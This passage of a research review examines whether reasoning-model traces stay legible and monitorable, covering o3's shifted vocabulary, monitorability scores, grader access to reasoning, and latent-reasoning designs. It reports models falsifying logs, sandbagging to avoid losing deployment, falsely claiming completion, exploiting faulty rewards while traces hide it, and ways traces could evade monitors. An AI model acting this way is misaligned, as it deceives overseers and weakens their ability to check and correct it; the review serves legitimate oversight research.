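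Their first theorem is that drift under outcome-based reward has no upper limit. They count any sequence of models as a training run if the expected reward never falls. The reward depends only on the answers, so replacing every trace with gibberish while keeping the answers the same would still satisfy the definition. Drift is limited under supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate a fixed set of written examples, because a model that strays too far from the examples predicts them badly.

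Both results concern what the training objective allows, which Sullivan and Koller say need not happen in practice. They cite a hypothesis that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the starting model.

A third theorem states that for any limit on drift, a looser limit permits a higher reward. Sullivan and Koller conclude that developers must accept more drift as they advance the frontier. This conclusion seems to me too strong, because the measure counts being right more often than people as drift. Suppose people get a problem right 90% of the time regardless of what they write while reasoning, and a model writes exactly the same traces as people do. If the model is right 99% of the time, its drift is about 0.14. At 99.99% it is 0.60, and at 99.9999% it is 1.06. Drift grows without limit as accuracy approaches 100%, even though the traces stay the same as people's.

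Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift in this theorem can come entirely from the answers. They reply that if a model followed people's mistaken reasoning with correct answers, the words of that reasoning would have to mean something new. But a model can also do better than people by writing sound, readable reasoning more often and unsound reasoning less often, which also counts as drift. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a better model must be harder to read, and the paper reports no experiment testing this.

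### Do new tasks cause drift?

Sullivan and Koller test another idea, that drift is a side effect of learning something new. If a model can already solve a task, training only has to make its existing behaviour more reliable, but a model that can't solve it has to discover new behaviour and may pick up new ways of using words in the process.

In one study, researchers trained three small models that had only been through pretraining (Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma-3-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B) on grade-school maths problems, each five times with reinforcement learning and five times by imitation. To measure legibility, they cut each trace at ten points and gave the text before each cut to three other small models, which had to predict the trace's final answer without seeing the question. They counted a trace as easy to follow if these models could predict its answer.

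| Model | Accuracy after reinforcement learning | Accuracy after imitation | Difference in legibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 23% | 32% | −0.24 |
| Gemma | 12% | 24% | −0.17 |
| Qwen | 79% | 63% | +0.02 |

A negative difference means traces were harder to follow after reinforcement learning than after imitation. Qwen, the exception, could already do most of the task. It had often given the right answer and then kept inventing more questions, so about two-thirds of its improvement came from learning to stop. The hypothesis predicts this pattern.

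The experiment also suggests that wording drifts in a different direction in each run. Sullivan and Koller tested how well the other four runs of the same model could read each run's traces. For Llama and Gemma, the runs trained by reinforcement learning were worse at reading one another's traces than the runs trained by imitation were. A developer therefore can't assume that a model's traces will be readable to another model with the same starting point and training data.

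I would not put much weight on the comparison yet. Imitation teaches a model to copy tidy worked solutions, so its traces would probably be easier to follow even if reinforcement learning had changed nothing. Llama and Gemma also still got most problems wrong, and a muddled trace is hard to follow even if every word keeps its usual meaning. In one trace, for example, Llama confused the cost of a dog with the cost of grooming it. Sullivan and Koller partly deal with this problem by comparing versions with similar accuracy, and the gap remained. But they had only one dataset and only one model that already knew the task, and the drift they saw was much milder than in some frontier models.

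### Mixed languages

R1-Zero's mixture of English and Chinese is the best-documented change of language in a large model. DeepSeek-AI attributes it to the pretrained model underneath, which had learned from text in several languages, mostly these two. For R1, it added a language-consistency reward:

language reward = words of the trace in the target language / all words of the trace

The procedure adds this to the rest of the reward. If a correct answer is worth 1, then one with a trace that is 70% English earns 1.7 and one with a trace entirely in English earns 2, while a wrong answer with a trace entirely in English earns 1. Training therefore discourages needless switching between languages but still rewards a switch that turns a wrong answer into a right one.

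DeepSeek-AI compared training with and without this term and found that it made performance slightly worse, but kept it because people prefer traces they can read. This loss may not occur in every case. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), on training a model to reason in Greek, cites a case in which a reward for accuracy alone reduced a small model's language consistency to zero, and adding a consistency term fixed this with no loss of accuracy. The same paper cites evidence that models under this kind of training gradually return to the language they know best. That is quite different from inventing a private code, and a monitor that knows both languages would have little trouble reading the traces. Sullivan and Koller also doubt that language mixing is drift in their sense, since bilingual people do it all the time.

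The language reward was one of several things that made R1's traces readable. Before reinforcement learning, DeepSeek-AI trained the model on thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational style. It later collected about 600,000 of the model's own correct traces for further training, after filtering out those with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. Some of the final training also rewarded harmlessness across the whole response, including the trace. R1's clean traces are therefore poor evidence of what outcome-based reward produces on its own, and R1-Zero is the better test.

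The language reward also has an obvious blind spot. A trace that reads "disclaim disclaim illusions" gets full marks, because each word is English.

Language mixing has also appeared in OpenAI's models. The system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from February 2026, reports tests by Apollo Research, an organisation that looks for deceptive behaviour in AI models. In these tests, 0.55% of the model's reasoning tokens were in a non-Latin script, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5 and 0.012% for a version of GPT-5.2. The foreign words often made sense in context as substitutes for English ones. They were more frequent when the reasoning had degraded into repetitive loops.

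These figures show a clear change between models but not its cause. The card reports no measurement of whether the foreign words made monitoring harder. The measure also misses any drift that stays within the Latin alphabet.

### The vocabulary of o3

o3's traces contain the strangest English of any well-known model's. In an earlier study of scheming, Schoen and colleagues compared how often words appeared in its traces and in ordinary web text from 2017. "Overshadow" appeared up to about 60,000 times as often in traces on difficult science questions as in the web text. The ratio is so large partly because the word is rare on the web, but the word plainly appeared too often in the traces to be an occasional slip. Such words were more common on the science questions than in the tests for scheming, which counts against the idea that the model used them to hide misconduct.

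This also occurs in later OpenAI models. Sullivan and Koller reproduce part of a GPT-5 trace from an evaluation by METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. The excerpt contains the line "Ear illusions" shortly before "Now final code steps".

Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, looked for illegible passages in the traces of 14 reasoning models. According to Sullivan and Koller's summary, frontier models sometimes wrote stretches of apparent nonsense within otherwise valid traces, and performance fell considerably when Jose removed them. This suggests that the apparent nonsense helps the models perform well. But removing it also makes a model continue from a trace with gaps, unlike anything it would have written itself, which could hurt performance even if the missing words meant nothing.

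Ordinary-looking words may be a bigger problem. OpenAI uses "metagaming" to mean reasoning about how somemight grade or oversee a task when this is not part of the scenario the model has been given, such as whether hidden tests will run after it submits its code. OpenAI's post on metagaming studies a stretch of o3's reinforcement learning that aimed only at capabilities. The model wrote "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" more often as this training went on, and increasingly used them to mean some grader or overseer outside the scenario.

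The researchers needed extensive manual review to find these terms. A count of unusual words quickly turns up "disclaim", but "scoreboard" is a normal word, and a monitor that takes it literally will miss that the model is reasoning about its own reward. METR noticed that GPT-5 also seemed to use "Redwood", from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, for nearly anything to do with safety or evaluation. In the five tests that OpenAI examined most closely, the model wrote "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI".

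In one test, the share of traces with metagaming rose steadily while the amount of reasoning stayed about the same, so longer traces do not explain this change. On alignment tests, the share of traces in which o3 mentioned that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6% over the same training. A monitor that could follow the vocabulary would therefore have learned more about the model's reasoning from the later traces than from the earlier ones.

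### Before and after safety training

After this stage, o3 went through safety training, which affected its traces differently. OpenAI compared a late version from the reinforcement learning with the released version. In the first test below, the model faces an impossible programming task and may falsely claim to have finished it. In the second, it learns that a high score will stop its deployment, so it has a reason to underperform. In the third, it can falsify a log to hide values that break a limit.

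| Test | Traces with metagaming, before and after | Misaligned actions, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible programming task | 62.1%, 58.3% | – |
| Deliberate underperformance | 23.5%, 54.5% | 1.7%, 10.8% |
| Falsifying a log | 54.9%, 2.7% | 95.2%, 0.7% |

OpenAI notes two possible explanations for the apparent success in the last row. The model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or it may have learned not to write down its thoughts about being graded. Readers can't tell which from the trace, because it would look the same either way.

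Safety training may also have made the wording worse. Bronson Schoen, a researcher at Apollo, has seen o3's traces from several stages of training. According to a comment on the post *OpenAI's myopia keeps causing alignment problems*, he thinks the most likely cause of their poor legibility is the supervised part of deliberative alignment, OpenAI's method of teaching a model to reason about its safety rules. In that part, the model learns to imitate selected traces. Traces from before safety training apparently lack the long repetitions of "disclaim" and "illusions", although they already contain odd grammar and words with shifted meanings.

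If that is right, reinforcement learning produced the shifted meanings, and a stage intended to make the model safer produced much of the gibberish. The evidence is the judgement of someone unusually well placed to make it, but nobody outside OpenAI has been able to repeat the comparison. The claim also makes o3 a weaker example of drift under outcome-based reward alone, because Guan and colleagues describe deliberative alignment as putting some direct pressure on the content of the trace.

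### Monitorability over two frontier training runs

Odd wording matters to an overseer only if it makes the model's behaviour harder to predict. Guan and colleagues argue that their tests already measure this, because g-mean² should fall if strange words hide information that a monitor needs.

Guan and colleagues scored early versions of o3 and of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a later coding model, at intervals during reinforcement learning. In both runs the average score rose considerably at the start. It then stayed fairly level for o3 but fell noticeably in the middle of the run for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. These changes largely followed the number of thinking tokens the models used. The researchers see no meaningful harm overall, but they stress that two runs are a small sample.

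The average conceals drops in o3's scores over the run on three of the simpler tests. Two of these tests used hints, and their scores probably dropped because the traces got shorter, as described earlier. In the third, the model had a reason to hide dangerous knowledge, but by the end it hardly ever did so, which left the score with almost nothing to measure. Guan and colleagues think they need to revise how they treat such cases. An average can rise slightly despite losses like these, for example if ten tests improve by 0.05 and three get worse by 0.15.

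A comparison between companies suggests that ugly traces can be informative. On the tests that needed no tools, with each model at its highest effort setting, o3 scored better than Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The comment on *OpenAI's myopia keeps causing alignment problems* points out that many people had thought Claude's traces very monitorable because they were so clean, and argues that it is wrong to call o3's traces obfuscated. I think that is fair if "obfuscated" means deliberately concealed. However, the monitor in these tests was GPT-5, and Guan and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI's models may have scored well partly because they share habits of language with it. GPT-5 also writes about "illusions". A person, or another company's model, might learn much less from the same text.

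### Early gains that depend on the training data

The early rise in monitorability also appears in models from outside OpenAI. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, looked for it in two small open-weight models, Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter distilled version of R1. They trained each model for 800 steps on maths, code, science or instruction following (tasks that test whether the model keeps to stated constraints), and on mixtures of these, rewarding only accuracy and format. They then measured g-mean², mostly with hints in the prompt.

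The table shows the largest gain over the original model in the first 300 steps and how far the rest of the run exceeded that peak. Both figures are averages over the two models.

| Training data | Gain in the first 300 steps | Further gain by step 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Everything except instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
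| Maths | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

Most of the gain in monitorability came early, and on maths it never returned to its early peak. The early figures are probably somewhat too high, because random fluctuation alone will make the best checkpoint beat the starting point. But this would affect every row, so it does not explain why some training data did better than others. Training sometimes reduced monitorability. Qwen3-4B trained on science became slightly less monitorable on science questions and a good deal less on code.

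Training on instruction following improved monitorability even when this training came last. After 600 steps on the other data, another 600 steps on instruction following raised Qwen3-4B's peak monitorability score from 0.54 to 0.64 and the smaller model's from 0.42 to 0.57. Becoming more capable did not reliably make a model easier to monitor. Accuracy and monitorability were only weakly correlated, and the correlation was positive or negative depending on the model and the subject.

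Xiong and colleagues examined the models' internals and found that higher scores went with less varied responses and more attention to the prompt. Models with higher scores often attended less to the trace while answering, and the study did not find that their answers drew more on it. Since the hint is in the prompt, a model that attends more to the prompt may simply mention the hint more. That would help a monitor in these tests, but it might not help a monitor detect a plan the model formed on its own.

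Allowing longer responses in training improved performance but seemed to hold back monitorability. Monitorability was also consistently lower on harder test questions. This may be due to the use of hints, because a model that can't solve a question would be more likely to take the offered answer, which requires no reasoning.

### When the trace and the answer come apart

A trace in perfect English can still stop reflecting what the model does. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* tests this with rewards that favour something other than what the task asks for. Across three tasks, three models learned to exploit the faulty reward while their traces continued to discuss the task as it was set. Monitorability stayed low as the exploitation became more common. The reward did not include a monitor, so the models had not learned this to avoid being caught.

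The same paper offers a partial remedy in which a language model looks at responses that earned different rewards at different points in training and infers a description of what earns reward. Training with this description raised monitorability by an average of 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the measure, and the models began to discuss the faulty reward openly.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, ask more directly whether the trace affects the answer. They cut a trace off after k tokens, force the model to answer, and record the probability p_k that it gives to the answer it eventually chose. For a trace of T tokens, the causal importance of reasoning is

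CIR = (1/T) × the sum over k of JS(p_k, p_T)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are the same. If the probability is 10% for the first half of the trace and 90% for the second half, CIR is about 0.18 (with natural logarithms). If it starts at 80% and rises to 90% halfway through, CIR is only about 0.005, because the probability was already close to its final value before the model wrote anything.

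Yu and colleagues' second measure, the sufficiency of reasoning, is closer to what a monitor needs. They delete the answer from the trace and ask another model, GPT-4o mini, to work it out twice, once with the question and once without. If the two results agree, the trace counts as clear enough by itself. As they say, this test is lenient because a trace can pass with steps missing.

One study trained Qwen2.5-3B separately on 40 kinds of puzzle. Causal importance fell on 19 of them and sufficiency on 17, so training did not reliably move either measure in one direction. At the end of training, 18 tasks had a causal importance below 0.1. On a geometry task, the model learned to write out slopes, line equations and the final intersection, and both measures rose. On a task that involved rearranging matrices, it became more accurate while its traces shrank to vague plans.

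This is probably because the model did not need written reasoning for many of these puzzles. When Yu and colleagues repeated the training without it, accuracy was about the same or better on the tasks where both measures had ended up low. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy had improved by more than 50 percentage points. Where the trace contributes nothing to the answer, a clear trace earns no more reward than a vague one, so the wording can change in any direction.

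Tasks on which the model's traces were clear at first tended to have clear traces at the end. A small amount of supervised training on good traces before reinforcement learning raised both measures, and they kept improving during it. Yu and colleagues also got better traces, with no loss of accuracy, by adding both measures to the reward. This means scoring the trace, so a developer has to consider whether the model will learn to reason more openly or to write whatever scores well.

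## Whether drift away from ordinary language is the default

Sullivan and Koller proved that outcome-based reward permits unlimited drift, but this leaves open whether traces will drift if developers do nothing to stop it. The argument that they will starts from the fact that outcome-based reward does not depend on readability. Its other premises are that ordinary language is not the most efficient code for reasoning, or at least leaves room for random changes that do not lower reward, and that reinforcement learning is now strong enough to pull a model away from its natural-language prior. If all of this is right, traces will stay readable only if developers act to keep them readable.

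The claim about reward proves little by itself. Such a reward does not favour grammar either, yet many reasoning models still write mostly grammatical sentences, because habits from pretraining last until something displaces them.

A more efficient code might displace ordinary language. Sullivan and Koller cite Zhu and colleagues (2026), who prompted models to compress text until humans couldn't read it and found that models could still read it about as well as the original. But that code came from prompting, and outcome-based training might never produce one like it.

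People who doubt that drift away from ordinary language is the default point out that human problem-solvers rarely invent languages. Mathematicians added the notation of calculus to the languages they already used. Lojban, which was designed to be less ambiguous than natural languages, has played no part in any important discovery. One weakness of the comparison is that people have to remain intelligible to each other, but a trace only has to work for the model that writes it. Another is that people have to work hard to design a language, whereas training changes how a model uses words as a side effect of everything else it learns.

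### The shorthand of DeepSeek V3.2

DeepSeek V3.2 is a prime candidate for developing a compact code, because DeepSeek-AI trained it with a length penalty. The company also used a language-consistency reward, as it had for R1. Anyone can read the model's traces in full.

One blogger gave V3.2 logic puzzles about the order of events named after animals. A program can generate endless puzzles of this kind, so the model had almost certainly not seen any particular one before. Its traces began in fairly complete sentences and became more clipped as they went on. Forms of "to be" grew rarer and the spaces after commas disappeared. Chinese phrases occasionally appeared, such as the one for "at least", despite the reward for keeping to one language.

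This shorthand often saves no tokens, even though it looks like the beginning of a private code. In one trace, the model abbreviated the name of each animal. "Dog" and "Fish" take one token each, but "Dg" and "Fs" take two. "Cat" and "Bird" take one token each, as do "Ct" and "Bd". A later passage that used the abbreviations came to 92 tokens, compared with 89 when the words were written out. A length penalty counts tokens, so it would not have favoured these abbreviations over the full words.

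The abbreviations make more sense as an imitation of human notes. People working through a long puzzle drop verbs and shorten names because writing fewer letters saves effort. A model that has seen many such notes in pretraining can adopt the same style, including the abbreviations. The length penalty may have made the style more common without shaping its details.

The Chinese in reasoning traces supports this reading. Most of it makes sense in context, but a few phrases contain the wrong character. In one, a model wrote the meaningless 也不知到 where 也不知道 ("don't know either") would fit. The last characters are both pronounced dào. People type Chinese by spelling out the sound and picking a character from a list, so someone in a hurry can easily pick the wrong one. The model presumably learned the mistake from text that people typed this way.

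These observations count against the idea that V3.2 was inventing a new language, but they are informal. The token counts come from one list of names and one passage. The comparison also restored only the missing letters, not the missing words, and leaving out "is" and "the" does save tokens. Some of the shorthand may therefore be an efficient response to the penalty, even if the abbreviations are not.

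Even text written by a person may not be readable to other people. Bronson Schoen compares drift to what happens in personal notes, where shorthand evolves until only the writer can follow it.

The token counts also don't measure random change. Some people who doubt the default-drift argument expect strange wording to disappear because it makes reasoning less efficient, which raises the developer's costs and which well-designed training should discourage. That is plausible for a trace that keeps repeating "disclaim", but it doesn't apply to an ordinary word that has taken on a new meaning, since "scoreboard" takes the same number of tokens whether it means a scoreboard or a hidden grader.

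### Is o3 the exception?

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argues against the idea that strong reinforcement learning pulls models away from ordinary language, because the models with the most of it do not have the strangest traces. Nostalgebraist has read traces from many model families, including Gemini, Grok, Qwen, GLM and Kimi, and has found nothing close to o3's vocabulary outside OpenAI. Some of these models are more capable than o3, and some probably went through more reinforcement learning. Even R1-Zero, which was trained with a simple procedure and little concern for readability, seemed much easier to read than o3.

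On this view, o3 is the case that needs explaining. Reinforcement learning at current levels could leave traces readable or unreadable, depending on details of the training procedure and how the model wrote beforehand. OpenAI's later models share some of o3's odd words, but they may have learned them from its traces. If so, they are not independent evidence that other training runs would produce similar language.

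The main evidence of illegible traces in other companies' models came from Jose, who found that R1, R1-Zero and the Qwen model QwQ often lapsed into nonsense before giving a coherent answer. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, nostalgebraist repeated the R1 part of that study. Both versions gave the model three attempts at each of the first 100 questions in a set of hard science problems, and used GPT-4o to grade how illegible the traces were. nostalgebraist meant to change only the company hosting the model, from Targon to Novita.

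| | Jose's run (Targon) | Rerun (Novita) |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partially correct answers | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

No trace in the rerun scored above 5, while Jose had reported scores above 7 for 29% of traces. On the questions where the original traces had been least legible, R1 was wrong 78% of the time in the first run and 48% in the second. This suggests that much of the gibberish came from a faulty installation. According to nostalgebraist, badly configured copies of R1 sometimes produce a jumble of unrelated tokens in both their traces and their answers, whereas o3 reuses particular words.

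Jose found the rerun convincing and accepted that the study's evidence doesn't support some of its claims. That weakens the earlier finding that models perform worse without their illegible passages, although Jose still thinks the finding is interesting and expects the Qwen results to depend less on the host. Even before the rerun, Jose had written in a summary that illegible reasoning might be no more effective than legible reasoning, because there was no real correlation between illegibility and performance across many attempts at the same question.

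After the rerun, R1 is no longer much evidence that drift is the default. It was already poor evidence against that view because of DeepSeek-AI's clean-up. The rerun did not cover R1-Zero.

### Schoen's reply

Schoen accepts that the released version of o3 is unusually degenerate, but he regards its long repetitions as a side issue. He is more concerned that words such as "watchers" had changed their meaning before safety training began. In his view, the argument that drift is the default does not depend on models developing a new language.

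One of his opponents replied that models may well give words slightly more formal meanings, but that bored nine-year-olds can do as much in five minutes. That is a fair objection to talk of alien languages, but it offers an overseer little reassurance, since adults can't understand children's code words unless they know them.

Schoen also questions what readable traces prove, because a developer may have trained on selected traces, or rewarded good ones, without disclosing it. He therefore regards the clean traces of Gemini and Grok as no evidence either way, and thinks Anthropic's models have always had significant pressure on their reasoning. He says newer OpenAI models also write more helpful-sounding traces, and that people should therefore suspect extra training on the trace before concluding that OpenAI has fixed a flaw in its methods.

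This makes the position hard to test, nostalgebraist argues. If illegible traces support default drift and legible ones only show that somebody intervened, no observation of a finished model could count against it. Nostalgebraist adds that, by Schoen's own account, OpenAI's intervention on o3 made its traces worse, so there is no reason to assume that other companies' interventions made theirs better. Schoen answers that this treats different kinds of training as the same, when imitating selected traces and rewarding pleasant-looking ones may not have the same effect.

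Both objections are sound, because an unknown intervention can't be evidence for drift and a model with an unknown history can't be much evidence against it. The two disagree more about what happens if nobody intervenes than about what can be done. Schoen thinks low-effort countermeasures would probably work without much loss of performance, but doubts that companies will be disciplined enough to use them.

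Comparisons between companies may also exaggerate how ordinary the other models' language is. Sullivan and Koller point to users' complaints about "Claudish", the idiosyncratic style of Anthropic's Claude models. Their example is "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", which means only owners can merge. Most people don't write this way, though a reader can work out the meaning and the language is far less strange than o3's.

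### When graders could read the reasoning

Some of the companies' own disclosures support Schoen's suspicion that readable traces have a complicated history. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) reports that a technical error let the code that calculates rewards read the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview, the company's most capable model that April, in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. These episodes involved operating a computer through its screen, office work, and a small set of science and engineering tasks. In some of them, a preference model, which scores text by how much people would like it, read the reasoning. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic does not know whether the error changed how Mythos Preview reasons.

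Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by Alex Mallen and Ryan Greenblatt, describes an earlier, separate error in Opus 4.6's training that exposed less than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end. In another earlier case, Opus 4's graders had access to the reasoning because Anthropic had not decided whether it wanted to avoid this.

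Mallen and Greenblatt say that a check of 100 random samples would probably have caught the 8% error. The chance of missing it would have been 0.92 to the power of 100, or about 1 in 4,000. The same check would have had at most a 1% chance of catching the smaller error. They suggest a better method: change the trace in a stored episode, leave everything else alone, and see whether the reward changes.

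OpenAI made a similar mistake when it let the language models grading some of its recent models read those models' reasoning. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines OpenAI's account of the mistake, which affected 1.5% of trajectories (complete attempts at a task) for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI found that access to the reasoning had no easily measurable effect on the grades, and that monitorability scores stayed fairly constant over the affected training. It also ran experiments that graded reasoning traces on purpose. Nearly all of them had more affected samples than any released model, and the properties OpenAI measured did not change substantially.

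Redwood Research finds this fairly reassuring but incomplete. If a model mentioned a desire for power in one trace in a thousand, and the grader penalised only those traces, the model could learn to stop mentioning it while the average monitorability score stayed the same. A small share of a frontier training run is also a lot of training. Redwood Research gives the example of a hypothetical ten-trillion-token run, where 1.5% would be 150 billion tokens.

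These accidents probably matter less to the question of drift than they seem to. Nobody told the graders to reward ordinary English, and most episodes were unaffected. In a post with Mallen, Greenblatt guesses that Claude models write out less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do, largely because Anthropic's training has in effect optimised the trace. He guesses that the accidents are not the main cause, and suspects a more ordinary one, that Claude does not distinguish sharply between its reasoning and its answers.

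### Inherited traces

Before reinforcement learning, a developer may train a new model to imitate reasoning from an older one. Anthropic says it did this early in Mythos Preview's training. The older models had themselves been trained this way on still older ones, going back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Anthropic also filtered some of this data with tools that could read the traces.

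A model with this history can write clean English for reasons unrelated to its own reinforcement learning. The same mechanism would explain why several OpenAI models share o3's odd words, and Redwood Research notes that OpenAI too sometimes trains models on their predecessors' outputs. Ten models descended from one ancestor may therefore amount to a single observation, so counting each model separately can overstate the evidence.

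Anthropic tested directly whether Mythos Preview uses words in private ways. It replaced the model's reasoning on maths problems with a paraphrase, and performance did not drop. If odd wording had carried hidden information, the paraphrase should have lost some of it. This is good evidence about how the model does maths, but the test would not reveal a private meaning of "watchers", because nothing in a maths problem depends on that word. It also can't show whether the wording stayed ordinary by default or because the model inherited a readable style.

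### Pressure on the answer that reaches the trace

Training can change the trace even when the developer hides it from every grader. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (2026) identifies two ways this happens. The same weights produce the trace and the answer, so a model that learns to write safe-looking answers may start to write safe-looking traces as well. The answer also depends on the trace that comes before it, so training reinforces whichever traces tend to lead to acceptable answers.

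For the second mechanism, suppose a task gives a reward of 1, reduced by 0.5 if the answer mentions a forbidden shortcut. If the model discusses the shortcut in its trace, the answer mentions it 80% of the time. If the trace leaves the shortcut out, the answer mentions it 20% of the time. The average rewards are 0.6 and 0.9, so training favours the trace that leaves it out, even though no grader has read either trace.

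In a simplified form, each attempt changes the model's weights by an amount proportional to

(T − P) × ∇ log p(trace) + (T − P) × ∇ log p(answer | trace)

T is the reward for the task and P is the penalty on the answer. Each ∇ term is the change in the weights that would make its piece of text more probable. P appears in the first term, which acts on the trace, even though the grader read only the answer. One remedy, called reward targeting, removes P from that term. Another uses separate models for the trace and the answer, so that training one cannot change the other.

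The paper's experiments show the effect in small models. In one, Qwen3-8B had to run a script to submit the answer to a puzzle. The correct answer was random, so the model could only get it reliably by reading the code that checked it. The experimenters penalised answers that mentioned this code. The model kept submitting the right answer but mentioned the code less often in its trace. Using both remedies together removed the effect with little loss of reward.

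The remedies worked less well when Qwen3-4B answered questions with a hint in the prompt. Penalising mentions of the hint in the answer also made the trace mention it less. Each remedy alone preserved the mentions in the trace but lowered the reward, and using both together reduced the reward almost to zero. In a third experiment, on polynomials, the penalty changed which method the model wrote out, so that experiment did not involve concealment.

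Companies reward their models for clear, polite and well-organised answers, which could plausibly make their traces clear and well organised too. The paper did not test this, since its penalties targeted particular content, not bad English. If this happens, it would explain why so many traces are readable without anyone having trained on them directly. It would also make readability a poor sign that a trace is complete, because the same pressure could remove whatever would look bad in an answer.

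### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Comparing finished models can't settle the dispute, because each company changes many things at once and publishes only some of them. A better test would start several training runs from the same pretrained model. In the baseline run, the model would not train on any earlier model's reasoning, and a program would reward only correct answers. Each of the other runs would add one thing: a set of clean starting traces, a set of odd ones, a reward for polished answers, a grader that can read the trace, or a length penalty. Mallen and Greenblatt's check could confirm that the trace was hidden from the graders in every run where it should be.

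If Schoen is right, words should change their meaning in the plain version, and clean starting traces alone should only delay this. If nostalgebraist is right, some versions without countermeasures should stay readable however long training lasts, and the starting traces should matter a great deal. If only the runs that reward polished answers stay readable, spillover is the likely explanation. Repeating each version several times would help to distinguish efficiency from chance, since a more efficient code should save tokens and random changes should differ from run to run.

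The experimenters would have to measure more than unusual words. They could paraphrase the traces and see whether performance falls, both on maths and on tasks that involve oversight. They could also check whether a monitor from another model family still predicts the model's behaviour.

*Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* describes a small version of this, in which researchers trained distilled versions of R1 on maths while varying the length budget, the penalty for moving away from a reference model, and the temperature. Several set-ups produced accurate answers after traces containing nonsensical tokens, especially at high temperatures, which make a model choose unlikely tokens more often. This fits nostalgebraist's claim that details of the procedure matter, and shows that a model can answer correctly without keeping its trace readable. But the distilled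 models had learned to reason from R1, whose traces DeepSeek-AI had already cleaned up, so the experiment could not show what happens without that clean-up.

A run of this kind would also have to be long, because drift that takes months of frontier training to develop might not appear in a small study. Only a few companies could afford it. They could learn something more cheaply by comparing traces from checkpoints they already have, saved before and after each stage of training, as OpenAI did for part of o3's training.

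## Architectures that reason in continuous vectors

An ordinary transformer has to write out long reasoning, even if the wording becomes hard to read, because only written tokens can carry information from its top layer back to its bottom layer. Designers can remove this limit by also sending vectors back. The model can then work through many steps without writing anything, or write ordinary text while doing some of its reasoning in the vectors.

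### Feeding the last vector back in

The best-known example is Coconut ("chain of continuous thought"), which Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) describe in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*. After an ordinary model writes a token, its next input is that token's embedding, the vector that represents the token at the bottom layer. Coconut skips the token and uses the top-layer vector as the next input. After a fixed number of these vectors, or "continuous thoughts", the model goes back to writing text.

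Proponents of reasoning in continuous vectors argue that most tokens in a written trace only keep the prose fluent, and that writing in text forces a model to commit to one approach too early. If a puzzle has two promising routes, the model has to name one of them in a written step. A vector could represent both until a later step rules one out.

A pretrained model has never received such vectors as input, so Hao and colleagues introduced them gradually, using two vectors for each written step in maths problems. For a three-step problem, the model first trains on the full written solution. In later stages, two vectors replace the first step, then four replace the first two, and finally six replace all three. Only the remaining text counts towards the training score, so the vectors have to help the model predict that text but don't have to encode the deleted sentences.

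This kind of training can also adjust the vectors directly. It traces an error in the answer back through each vector and shifts the numbers slightly to reduce it, which it can't do through a choice between tokens. Sheffield and colleagues think this makes a representation especially likely to become hard to monitor, because the small changes need not correspond to anything people can understand.

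### Running the same layers several times

A model with recurrent depth, or looping, runs some of its layers repeatedly before it produces each token. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built one with 3.5 billion parameters. Its middle layers form a block that can run as many times as the user chooses, while the other layers run once. The number of layers a vector passes through is

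effective depth = fixed layers + loops × looped layers

Some models run all their layers more than once. For example, ByteDance's Ouro-2.6B runs its 48 layers four times, for an effective depth of 192 (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026, *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*).

Looping adds computation without adding parameters, and it needs no special training data. A looped model need not be unusually deep, since a developer could replace 120 layers with 60 that run twice and keep the same depth. But once a model can loop, a developer can easily make it deeper by going from two loops to eight.

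### Refining a whole block of text

Text diffusion models refine many tokens in parallel rather than writing them from left to right. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall et al., 2026) describes one from Google DeepMind. DiffusionGemma starts with a block of 256 random tokens and predicts a better token for every position at once, using the positions both before and after it. It keeps the tokens it is fairly sure of, replaces the others with new random ones, and repeats the process, usually for 12 to 16 passes and at most 48. It then adds the finished block to the prompt and starts on another.

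Between passes, DiffusionGemma carries forward the draft text and one vector per position. If the model gives "cat" a probability of 60% at some position and "dog" 40%, the vector is 0.6 times the embedding of "cat" plus 0.4 times the embedding of "dog". The draft shows only one word there, but the next pass can take both into account. Some other diffusion models, such as LLaDA and Dream, carry forward only the draft.

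### Counting the steps between readable tokens

Opaque serial depth is the longest run of computing steps that passes through no readable text. It is calculated below for a 60-layer model, counting each layer as one step.

| Design | Calculation | Longest unread stretch |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 60 | 60 |
| Four loops before each token | 4 × 60 | 240 |
| Six vector thoughts before the answer | 6 × 60 + 60 | 420 |

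In the last row, six passes produce the six vectors and a seventh produces the first token of the answer.

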